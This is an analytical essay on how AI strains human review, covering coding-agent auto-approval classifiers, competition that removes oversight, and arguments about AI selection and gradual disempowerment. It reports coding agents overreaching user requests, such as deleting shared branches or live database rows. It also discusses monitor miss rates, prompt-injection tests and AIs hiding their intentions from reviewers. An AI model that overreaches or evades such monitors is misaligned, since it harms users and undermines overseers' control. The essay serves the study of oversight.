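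AI can also make careful work harder to reward by making passable work easier. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a firm that can't observe how carefully its employees work. Suppose that a successful result is worth $300 to the firm, that careful work always succeeds and that quick work succeeds 80 percent of the time. AI reduces the effort of careful work a little and the effort of quick work a lot:

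| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's effort, careful work | $30 | $25 |
| Employee's effort, quick work | $20 | $5 |
| Pay per success needed for careful work | $50 | $100 |
| Firm's profit from careful work | $250 | $200 |
| Firm's profit from quick work | $220 | $235 |

The firm switches to quick work once its employees have AI, although careful work would create $40 more total value. The firm also earns less profit than it did before AI. In the model, employees who can adopt AI on their own do so even when both they and the firm end up worse off.

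These models leave out much of what motivates professionals. A doctor may check carefully out of conscience or fear of losing a licence. Employers can also observe some effort, for example by recording whether a reviewer opened the original document. But such records can mislead. Many of the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues watched stayed busy with generic checks that could not have revealed the mistake.

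### More output per reviewer

A reviewer who is attentive and well paid can still run out of time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the limit as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time needed to review one properly and C is the reviewers' total time. If V grows and C does not, reviewers must skip some outputs or rush them all.

More output can outweigh better accuracy. If the number of submissions triples while the AI's error rate halves, harmful approvals rise by half, because 3 × ½ = 1.5. That assumes the reviewers keep the same catch rate, which they may not have time to do:

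| | Submissions | Errors | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| After, same catch rate | 3,000 | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| After, only a third checked | 3,000 | 150 | 30 | 120 |

In the last row, the reviewers catch half as many errors as before and miss three times as many. A manager who sees only the caught errors might conclude that quality has improved.

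Patent offices provide some evidence that reviewers find less when they have less time per case. Naito cites research showing that when promotions left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, but that month may have been exceptional.

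Hiring more reviewers helps for a while, but it may not keep up with the workload. If the work grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. The argument is strongest where anyone can submit work, as with patent applications and court filings. AI does not directly increase the number of patients a hospital X-rays, although the hospital might ask each radiologist to read more scans.

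### What planted errors, pay and training can change

Planted errors can restore the incentive to check. Yin and colleagues propose deliberately making the AI's answer wrong in a small share of cases and paying the reviewer a bonus for each planted error they correct. If 2 percent of cases contain a planted error, the reviewer from the earlier example needs a bonus of $62.50. The firm pays it in only 1.6 percent of cases, so it costs $1 per case on average, however accurate the AI becomes. But the firm has to know the right answers to the planted cases, make those cases look ordinary, and remove any planted error the reviewer misses before it does harm.

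Planted targets can also help people notice rare things. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10 percent of displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and gave feedback on them, or added a short block in which a T was common, the students found more of the ordinary targets. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. Airports already do something similar by adding fake images of weapons to luggage X-rays.

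But planted errors mostly help people find errors of the same kind. When the students looked for two different letters, their improvement on each letter increased with how often the researchers planted it. A firm can plant the mistakes it knows about, but these may not prepare reviewers for a new kind of failure. A firm could also have two people review each case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen each case.

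Making reviewers more vigilant can also increase false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. When the AI is very accurate, even a small rise in how often reviewers override correct outputs can cancel the benefit of catching more errors.

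Paying people more to find rare targets has a limited benefit. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but a target's rarity affected their performance more than its reward did.

Reviewer training probably works best when it includes many errors. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. About 20 percent of the cells that participants labelled were abnormal, and they missed fewer of these when half of the cells they got feedback on were abnormal than when only 20 percent were. Feedback on every ordinary case could make reviewers miss more errors. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told the right answer after each trial, probably because the feedback kept reminding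 them how rare the targets were.

Reviewers may also need practice in doing the work themselves. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI generated everything. A reviewer who has lost the skill to recognise an error will miss it, however attentive or well paid they are. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making physicians decide before they see the AI's answer might preserve their skills. This did not make physicians more accurate in the experiment, and a single session was too short to test whether it preserves their skills.

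None of these remedies gives reviewers more time, and planted errors take up a little of it. Naito instead proposes limiting how much work enters review. A patent office with 100 examiner hours a week would take on only the applications its examiners could review in that time and queue the rest. In simulations with assumed growth rates, this limit delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers and better tools alone. Applicants would wait longer, and a firm may be unwilling to accept a similar limit if its competitors do not wait.

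## Coding agents: how per-action approval gave way to automated checks

Coding agents write and run code by themselves. People use them to get more done, so limiting how much work enters review, as Naito proposes for patent offices, would suit them badly. Their makers instead sped up review by having a second AI model approve most of the actions a person used to approve. Anthropic has published detailed figures on this change in its coding agent, Claude Code.

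### When users approved every action

Claude Code originally asked its user before it changed a file or ran a command, so the user had to approve every action that could do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. A developer might answer dozens or hundreds of permission requests in a day. Users approved 93 percent of requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which users approve out of habit after many requests that were almost all harmless.

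Many users had already stopped reviewing some or all actions, so without automated checks those actions would often have run unchecked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. Some of these rules allowed any Python script, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with nearly all permission requests turned off.

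Anthropic's February 2026 usage study found that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent, as The Decoder reported. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, where a turn is the agent's work between two user messages. Many of them had apparently moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

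Someone who approves each action can refuse it before it happens and has less need to interrupt, so the extra interruptions don't prove that experienced users watched more closely. Anthropic saw the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust, but acknowledged in its study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval was the default. Some of the rise may therefore just reflect users adjusting the program to their preferences. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start.

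### How the automated check works

On 24 March 2026 Anthropic released an optional "auto mode", in which a separate AI model, the classifier, checks whether an action matches what the user asked for (Willison 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*).

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code reads and searches files without a check because neither action can change anything, and it edits files in the project's folder without one because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. The classifier judges most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. It looks for actions that destroy data, send data to outside systems, weaken security or go beyond the user's request. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code) and it tries to delete them from the team's shared server, the classifier should block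 the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking. If it objects, the model reasons about the action step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do more than the user wanted:

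| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The full classifier therefore has a catch rate of 83 percent and a false override rate of 0.4 percent. By the break-even formula, it reduces the number of wrong decisions if more than about one in 200 of the actions it checks is overreaching. It can be useful even when such actions are much rarer, because a wrong block usually just makes the agent try again, while a wrong approval can destroy data.

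The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and withholds the files and web pages the agent has read because they may contain an attacker's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. An attentive user is less likely to make this mistake, because they know what they meant.

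When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it stops.

### From option to default

In March, Anthropic aimed auto mode mainly at people who would otherwise skip permission requests. It told users who carefully approved every action that switching to it was "arguably a regression". On 14 August, it made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans (also reported by Hall, 2026, in *PSA*). At about the same time, it stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's computing. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week.

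By 12 November, Claude Code's interactive sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists some exceptions, such as organisations that have configured the program to comply with US health-privacy law. Users can return to manual approval at any time.

### People compared with the classifier

Anthropic justified the new default partly with an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code on an artificial project. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case.

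The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. This would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent but interrupted the testers at every request.

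Approval fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. Even early in a session, they stopped only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. That fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

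Anthropic also found that users approve 97 percent of requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. The 97 percent approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because nearly all of the actions are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The classifier lets through an even larger share of ordinary actions. The rejected plans show that users don't accept everything the agent proposes, though many of the rejections may be requests for a revision, since a user who turns down a plan can tell Claude Code what to change.

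### How much the comparison proves

The testers may have been less careful than developers at work, because mistakes in an artificial project do no harm, or more careful, because they knew someone was evaluating them. Real developers would match the classifier only if they caught more than six times the share of dangerous commands that the testers caught. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the classifier stops more dangerous commands than people who click through requests out of habit.

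The experiment is much weaker evidence against a careful reviewer who knows the project. It used a clearly dangerous command, which tests whether people are paying attention but not whether they can spot an ordinary-looking command that would delete a colleague's work. Some of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's earlier test came from employees who had refused the action, so people who read the requests do sometimes catch such mistakes. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the reviewers or the classifier wrongly blocked safe commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

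Anthropic's second comparison uses sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

These shares depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions and 381 manual ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 2.4 and 6.3 percent, even though both modes were equally safe. People may also choose manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends. That would make manual approval look worse even if it prevented some harm.

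Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer proposes to add to a shared project. This is a correlation, and the most productive developers may have been the first to switch. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that early adopters of AI tools at one software company were already far more productive than their colleagues before they adopted the tools.

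Anthropic benefits when customers find long runs practical. It promotes auto mode as a way to leave its newer models working for hours, and *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside tests, and Anthropic commissioned two. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

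Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without permission checks, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Neither company compared the classifier with human reviewers.

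Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he checks each step of such work by hand because he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. Kai Zhou at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own code but reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical, but they show that a developer can hand over routine approvals and still review the few most important actions.

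### Other coding tools

OpenAI released a similar check for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex used to ask the user before doing anything outside its sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and websites it can reach. With the new feature, a separate agent decides whether to allow the action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed approval, and the reviewing agent approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so a person would have been interrupted three times instead of 720.

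In tests with artificial examples, the reviewing agent stopped 90.3 percent of overreaching actions. Trębacz and colleagues did not measure how many of the same actions people would have stopped. They justify using the agent much as Anthropic does, arguing that frequent approval requests lead users to approve things they don't understand or turn off the protections. They also warn that the agent does not protect against an AI that deliberately hides its intentions, because it could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

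Codex's auto-review feature has an agent review approval requests in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits. The coding agent's turn ends if the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50. OpenAI has been slower than Anthropic to change the default. In May 2026, Codex still sent requests to the user by default, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026). In August, an update made it simpler to hand approvals to the reviewing agent, according to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026).

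Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, stopped offering new users its "Ask Every Time" setting on 22 May 2026, according to the company's *Run Modes*, though they could still get the same behaviour by other means. A week later, it made automatic review the recommended default. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 percent of chats are interrupted at least once.

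Gomes and McPeak also argue that people stop reading after enough repeated requests. According to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, Cursor's approval window had a pre-ticked box that turned on automatic review when the user clicked "Run". A user who had stopped reading could give up manual approval without meaning to, so adoption figures for such a feature may overstate how many people chose it.

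Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all introduced an automated reviewer between March and May 2026. All three said that human approval constantly stopped work and caught little. This differs from the argument about doctors, which is that they can make a good AI's answers worse by overruling them. Not every tool had changed as much. In a post titled *Zero-Approval "Fast Mode" for Iterative Agent*, one user of Google's Antigravity complained that it still asked for frequent approvals and was slower than a rival's automatic mode.

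### Review of finished code

A developer who no longer approves individual actions can still review the finished code. Teams at Nuro and Adobe, for example, let Claude Code work in auto mode and then review its pull requests. The reviewer makes one large decision instead of hundreds of small ones, but the review comes too late to stop the agent from deleting something. This review is also under pressure, because agents produce code faster than people can read it.

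A study by He et al. followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with AI. Ten months later, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The researchers estimate that each developer's own use of AI accounts for roughly a 1.5-fold increase, and they can't say how much of the rest was due to AI.

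The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company closed the gap mostly with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. People approved roughly half of all pull requests without comment throughout the study, so the number of silent approvals about tripled. Some of these reviewers may have read the code closely and found nothing to say. But the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while their silent approvals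 doubled, so human review probably became less thorough for many changes.

Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human reviewers had been catching many serious errors that the AI reviewers missed, reversals would probably have risen.

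However, a reversal happens only when someone notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change. A team may instead repair the fault in a later change, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues point out that counting reversals also misses service failures and code that has become harder to maintain. The study ended soon after AI began writing about 90 percent of the company's pull requests, so slow-growing problems had little time to appear.

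The rise in bug fixes may even point to a downside. The researchers estimate that, at the levels of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They had no records of when the bugs arose, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. Changes also weren't assigned to human review at random. If the company let its safest changes skip human review, the flat reversal rate is weak evidence of what would happen if riskier ones skipped it too.

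Human review is also declining elsewhere. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects produced more code, but people wrote fewer review comments per line, and far fewer still on code from automated accounts. This need not mean that reviewers had become less careful, since longer and more repetitive code may need fewer comments per line. The paper also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

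AI reviewers have not clearly eased the workload of the remaining human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who used AI review did not report less difficulty in keeping up with the volume of code. OpenAI, which has an AI review every pull request, deliberately let its reviewer miss somewhat more faults so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many. That tradeoff is sensible when a person also reads the code, but riskier when nobody does. The software company StrongDM's instructions to its coding agents forbid human review of the code.

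## How competition turns the cost of review into its removal

StrongDM's managers could forbid human review of the company's code because they both pay for the reviewers and set the rules. Other organisations keep reviewers who cost more than they seem to be worth. Whether an organisation removes review because of its cost depends on who sees that cost, who pays it, what rivals may do and who is harmed.

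Competition leads managers to remove human review only if they can see its cost and bear that cost themselves. A hospital's accounts show a radiologist's fee but not the correct AI readings that the radiologist wrongly overrides, so the hospital is more likely to drop review to save money than to improve accuracy. A manager whose bonus depends on output has a reason to cut a slow check, but a manager who can bill someone else for the check does not.

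Competition leads to the removal of review only if rivals are free to drop it and can win business by doing so. If the law requires every hospital to have a radiologist sign each report, no hospital can undercut the others by leaving out the signature.

Competition can lead a firm to remove a useful reviewer for good only if the harm the reviewer prevented comes late or falls on other people. Otherwise the firm soon suffers that harm itself and brings the reviewer back. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses the term "capability debt" for one kind of late harm, in which an organisation keeps up its visible output while weakening the skills, review capacity and apprenticeships behind it. For example, a hospital that stops training radiologists may notice nothing for ten years and then find that nobody on its staff can tell when the software is wrong.

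### When dropping review pays

Competition does some good when it removes a reviewer who only lowers accuracy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did when they and the AI had seen the same shadow. Above some level of capability, the AI alone does better than a person who uses it. If the two rely on largely the same information, the AI reaches that level as soon as it is better than the person. Training people to recognise repeated evidence would raise that level. But the model counts only decision errors, so it can't show whether the reviewer was also preventing some other harm.

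If the reviewer was preventing other harm, firms may drop review even though all of them lose by it. Suppose that two firms compete and each earns these profits, in millions of dollars a year:

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 10 | 7 |
| Firm drops review | 12 | 9 |

A firm earns 2 more by dropping review, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it and earn 9 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

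The figures could arise like this. Each firm earns 10 when both keep review. A firm that drops review saves 1, and if its rival keeps review, it also takes business worth 2 from that slower rival. But each firm that drops review causes accidents that make customers distrust the whole industry, which costs each firm 1. A firm that drops review alone earns 10 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 12, and its rival earns 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. If both drop it, neither takes business from the other, and each earns 10 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 9.

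Without the accidents, each firm would still drop review whatever its rival did, but both would be better off, with 11 each. So when firms drop review under pressure from rivals, that alone doesn't show whether the review was useful.

If the accidents hurt only bystanders, the firms also earn 11 each, so they face no dilemma and have no financial reason to want a rule that makes everyone keep review. Firms whose earnings would fall from 10 to 9 should welcome such a rule.

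Two firms that compete for years might avoid the dilemma without a rule. A firm that drops review gains 2 in the first year, but if its rival then does the same, it loses 1 in every later year. A firm will therefore keep reviewing if it values a dollar of profit next year at least two-thirds as much as a dollar this year. But this works only if the rival notices the change, and a firm whose reviewers approve everything unread still appears to have review.

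The dilemma gets worse with more firms, because each one bears a smaller share of the harm it causes. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows this for a different harm. In the paper's model, a firm that replaces workers with AI saves on wages, but the workers it lays off buy less from every firm. Firms automate so much that both workers and owners lose, even when they foresee this result, and more competition increases the excess automation. Of the remedies the paper considers, only a tax on automation works. Distrust after accidents would similarly spread across an industry, though nobody has measured how large that effect is for human review.

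### How fast review can disappear

Firms without reviewers could take over a market just by growing faster, but this would be slow. If they start with a share s of the market and grow 3 percent more per quarter than the others, their share after n quarters is

s × 1.03ⁿ / (s × 1.03ⁿ + 1 − s).

Starting from 10 percent, these firms reach about 17 percent after five years and 54 percent after twenty. With an advantage of 1 percent per quarter, they reach only 20 percent after twenty years. Regulators would have plenty of time to see whether these firms caused more accidents.

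Imitation can be much faster. If each quarter firms with a tenth of the remaining reviewed business follow their rivals in dropping review, unreviewed business grows from 10 to 89 percent of the market in five years. Customers can move faster still where switching is easy, as when London's futures exchange lost nearly all of one market within a year. A manager's target, or a new default setting in software such as a coding agent, can change the way many people work before any rival has won a customer.

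Even without rivals, a firm may give AI work that its employees do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps. The AI can carry out several steps in a row, and a person checks only the final result. Each time the firm gives a middle step to a person, it breaks this chain and has to pay for another check.

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and catches every failure, and the AI tries again at no cost after each one. The AI succeeds 95 percent of the time on steps 1 and 3 but 80 percent on step 2, which a person can do perfectly in 9 minutes.

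| Who does step 2 | Calculation | Expected human time |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10/0.95 + 9 + 10/0.95 | 30 minutes |
| AI, with one check after step 3 | 10/(0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95) | 14 minutes |

If step 2 stood alone, a person should do it, because checking the AI's work would take 12.5 minutes. But when step 2 is part of the chain, leaving it to the AI takes less time. A small improvement in the AI can therefore lead a firm to remove several checks at once.

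Demirer and colleagues found some evidence for this in records of how people use AI. AI does steps in unbroken runs more often than would happen by chance, and it is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. Their model assumes that checking the end of a long chain takes no more effort than checking one step. That seems doubtful when the AI both collects the data and writes the report, because a polished report can hide the wrong data.

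Economic theory doesn't settle whether the change will be gradual. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that mix people and AI gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. But under other assumptions about how well people and AI combine, each firm uses only people or only AI, and the all-human firms disappear once AI production becomes cheaper.

### Selection among AI systems

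In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) sees the loss of oversight as part of an evolutionary process. Natural selection requires variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread, but it doesn't require genes. AI systems differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some more than others, so Hendrycks expects selection to shape them.

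In the scenario he describes, people check an AI's work carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks "in the name of efficiency". It then gives the AI vaguer tasks and more power. For example, it asks for a new campaign instead of describing each advertisement, and later it lets the AI use a bank account and hire staff. Companies that make these changes outcompete those that refuse.

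Hendrycks also expects the successful AIs to be selfish, in the sense that they spread at people's expense, intentionally or not. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will often earn more. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build AIs that are more intelligent and less well understood.

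In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that evolution produces selfish creatures when selection is blind, whereas people choose which AIs to copy. They compare this to domestication, in which breeders have made dogs compete for centuries but could select for obedience. Competition has also made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am.

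Hendrycks accepts that companies have some financial reasons to make AI safer but thinks the demand for performance outweighs them. He points out that developers gave up programs with rules they could inspect, such as Deep Blue, for neural networks that work better but are harder to understand. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI's opacity and many uses make it harder to regulate than aircraft, and that AIs that copied themselves without human supervision would be very dangerous. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry still regards natural selection as a proven source of selfish behaviour, which he contrasts with the theory that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek power.

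The domestication argument is a good reply to the prediction of selfish AIs, but it does less to show that human review will survive. Even if an AI is perfectly obedient, a manager can remove its human reviewers because they are slow. Customers will prevent this only if they can see the harm, as they can when an airliner crashes. A patient whose cancer the software missed may not find out for years, and may never learn that no radiologist looked at the scan.

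The months without a correction in Hendrycks's scenario are also weak evidence that rare disasters won't happen. Hendrycks acknowledges that the scenario is speculative, but this step requires only that people make the ordinary mistake of treating such evidence as strong.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no AI seeks power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work. As AI replaces that work, people lose their income and their influence over the decisions they used to make.

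Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps so large that they can't compete. Reviewers are slower than AI, and a company can copy an AI but has to train each new reviewer for years. Employment law also makes people more expensive. Automation can also happen faster because people expect it, since fewer students will train as radiologists if they think software will soon read every scan.

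Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters might fail to win limits, because companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence voters and laws. A government that relied on taxes from AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this account for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also organise, protest and fight over new technology, which can slow or reverse its spread. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, brought people back into its fraud decisions after a class action. But the people whom the agency's MIDAS system wrongly accused knew about the accusations and could go to court. People are less likely to protest against harm that nobody can trace to a missing reviewer.

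A more basic objection is that people who own companies or run governments want to keep their power. They could let AI make thousands of decisions while keeping the right to replace it and to spend the profits. If the AI followed their wishes, it could compete as effectively as an AI that answered to nobody. They could also ask it whether a proposed change would make them lose control. On this view, a company can remove all its reviewers without its owners giving up anything they care about.

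The counterargument is that owners need to make sure the AI follows their wishes, and a rival that skips this work will move faster. How much that matters depends on whether the work sets a company back once or continually. Suppose that careful and careless companies each have half of a market. If being careful shrinks the careful companies once by 10 percent, they end up with 47 percent of the market and stay there. If it slows their growth by about 3 percent every quarter, they have less than 9 percent after twenty years. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because that depends on how often new AI systems would need expensive new checks.

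Even if the objection is right, it gives most people little reassurance, because owners who keep control of their AI may still have no reason to pay for a reviewer who protects patients or welfare recipients.

### People at the remaining bottlenecks

Some economists expect automation to make the remaining human work more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which one badly done task spoils the whole result. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others.

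Suppose a lawyer has ten hours to divide between reading documents and planning strategy. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the case is the product of the two qualities. Working alone, the lawyer does best with five hours on each, for a value of 5 × 5 = 25. If software reads the documents with a quality of only 4, the lawyer can spend all ten hours on strategy, and the value rises to 4 × 10 = 40. The lawyer's work has become more valuable even though the software reads less well than the lawyer did.

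Gans and Goldfarb's argument is a reason to expect people to move to tasks that AI does badly. For a radiologist, that might mean talking to the treating doctor about an unusual case rather than checking every scan. The argument is a reason to expect human reviewers to stay only if checking is itself a bottleneck, meaning that a person does it better than any affordable machine and a missed error ruins the result.

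In Demirer and colleagues' model, a firm may automate even a task that people do better, because handing the work to a person and back costs too much. Human reviewers may also have less to contribute as AI improves, as happened in chess, where stronger engines left their human partners almost no useful work.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans writes that if software does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent may fill everyone's day, or the firm may need fewer people, depending largely on whether lower prices bring in more customers. He also warns that the effect on wages becomes hard to predict once a firm can credibly threaten to automate the whole job. He therefore recommends asking which tasks remain in each occupation instead of making one forecast for all of them.

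*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) says the evidence that people are moving towards judgment and oversight comes so far from experiments and early adopters, and does not yet describe the whole labour market. People may also be bad at the work they move to. For example, someone who no longer reads ordinary scans loses practice but still has to judge the hardest ones.

### Electronic trading

Financial exchanges provide unusually clear evidence of what competition does to slow human work. In 1997 traders at Liffe, London's futures exchange, still made deals by shouting and signalling to each other on a trading floor. Its rival in Frankfurt, the DTB (later Eurex), matched orders by computer. Both offered futures on German government bonds, known as Bunds. These shares come from Hulse (1998), in *The end of Liffe as we know it*, and from 1998 reports in The Independent:

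| Date | Liffe's share of Bund futures |
|---|---|
| Summer 1997 | about 70% |
| End of January 1998 | about 44% |
| End of February 1998 | 39% |
| April 1998 | 19% |
| Typical day in July 1998 | about 3% |

In July 1997 Liffe's board called floor trading "the fairest and most efficient" system and expected to keep it. The following March, after the exchange had lost most of the Bund market, the board announced it would build an electronic system. In June, members backed the change with 98 percent of the vote.

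The timing is strong evidence that competition forced Liffe to change. Its traders were already expensive when it had 70 percent of the market, so their pay alone can't explain why the board changed its mind eight months later. The board also hadn't discovered that computers made fewer mistakes. The Independent reported in June 1998 that customers left because they found Frankfurt's system cheaper and quicker.

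The effect of speed is harder to separate from that of price. Liffe charged over 50 percent more per Bund contract than Frankfurt, and The Independent quoted the Frankfurt exchange crediting both its aggressive pricing and its technology. But some of the price difference probably came from the floor itself, since Hulse reports that floor trading cost three or four times as much as screen trading.

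Liffe's floor kept its lead in short-term interest-rate futures for longer. An exchange spokesperson said that these contracts were more complex and better suited to floor trading. Their complexity delayed the switch to screens by little more than a year. FX Markets' *Liffe Announces Breakneck Switch To Electronic Trading* reported that Liffe moved them in November 1999.

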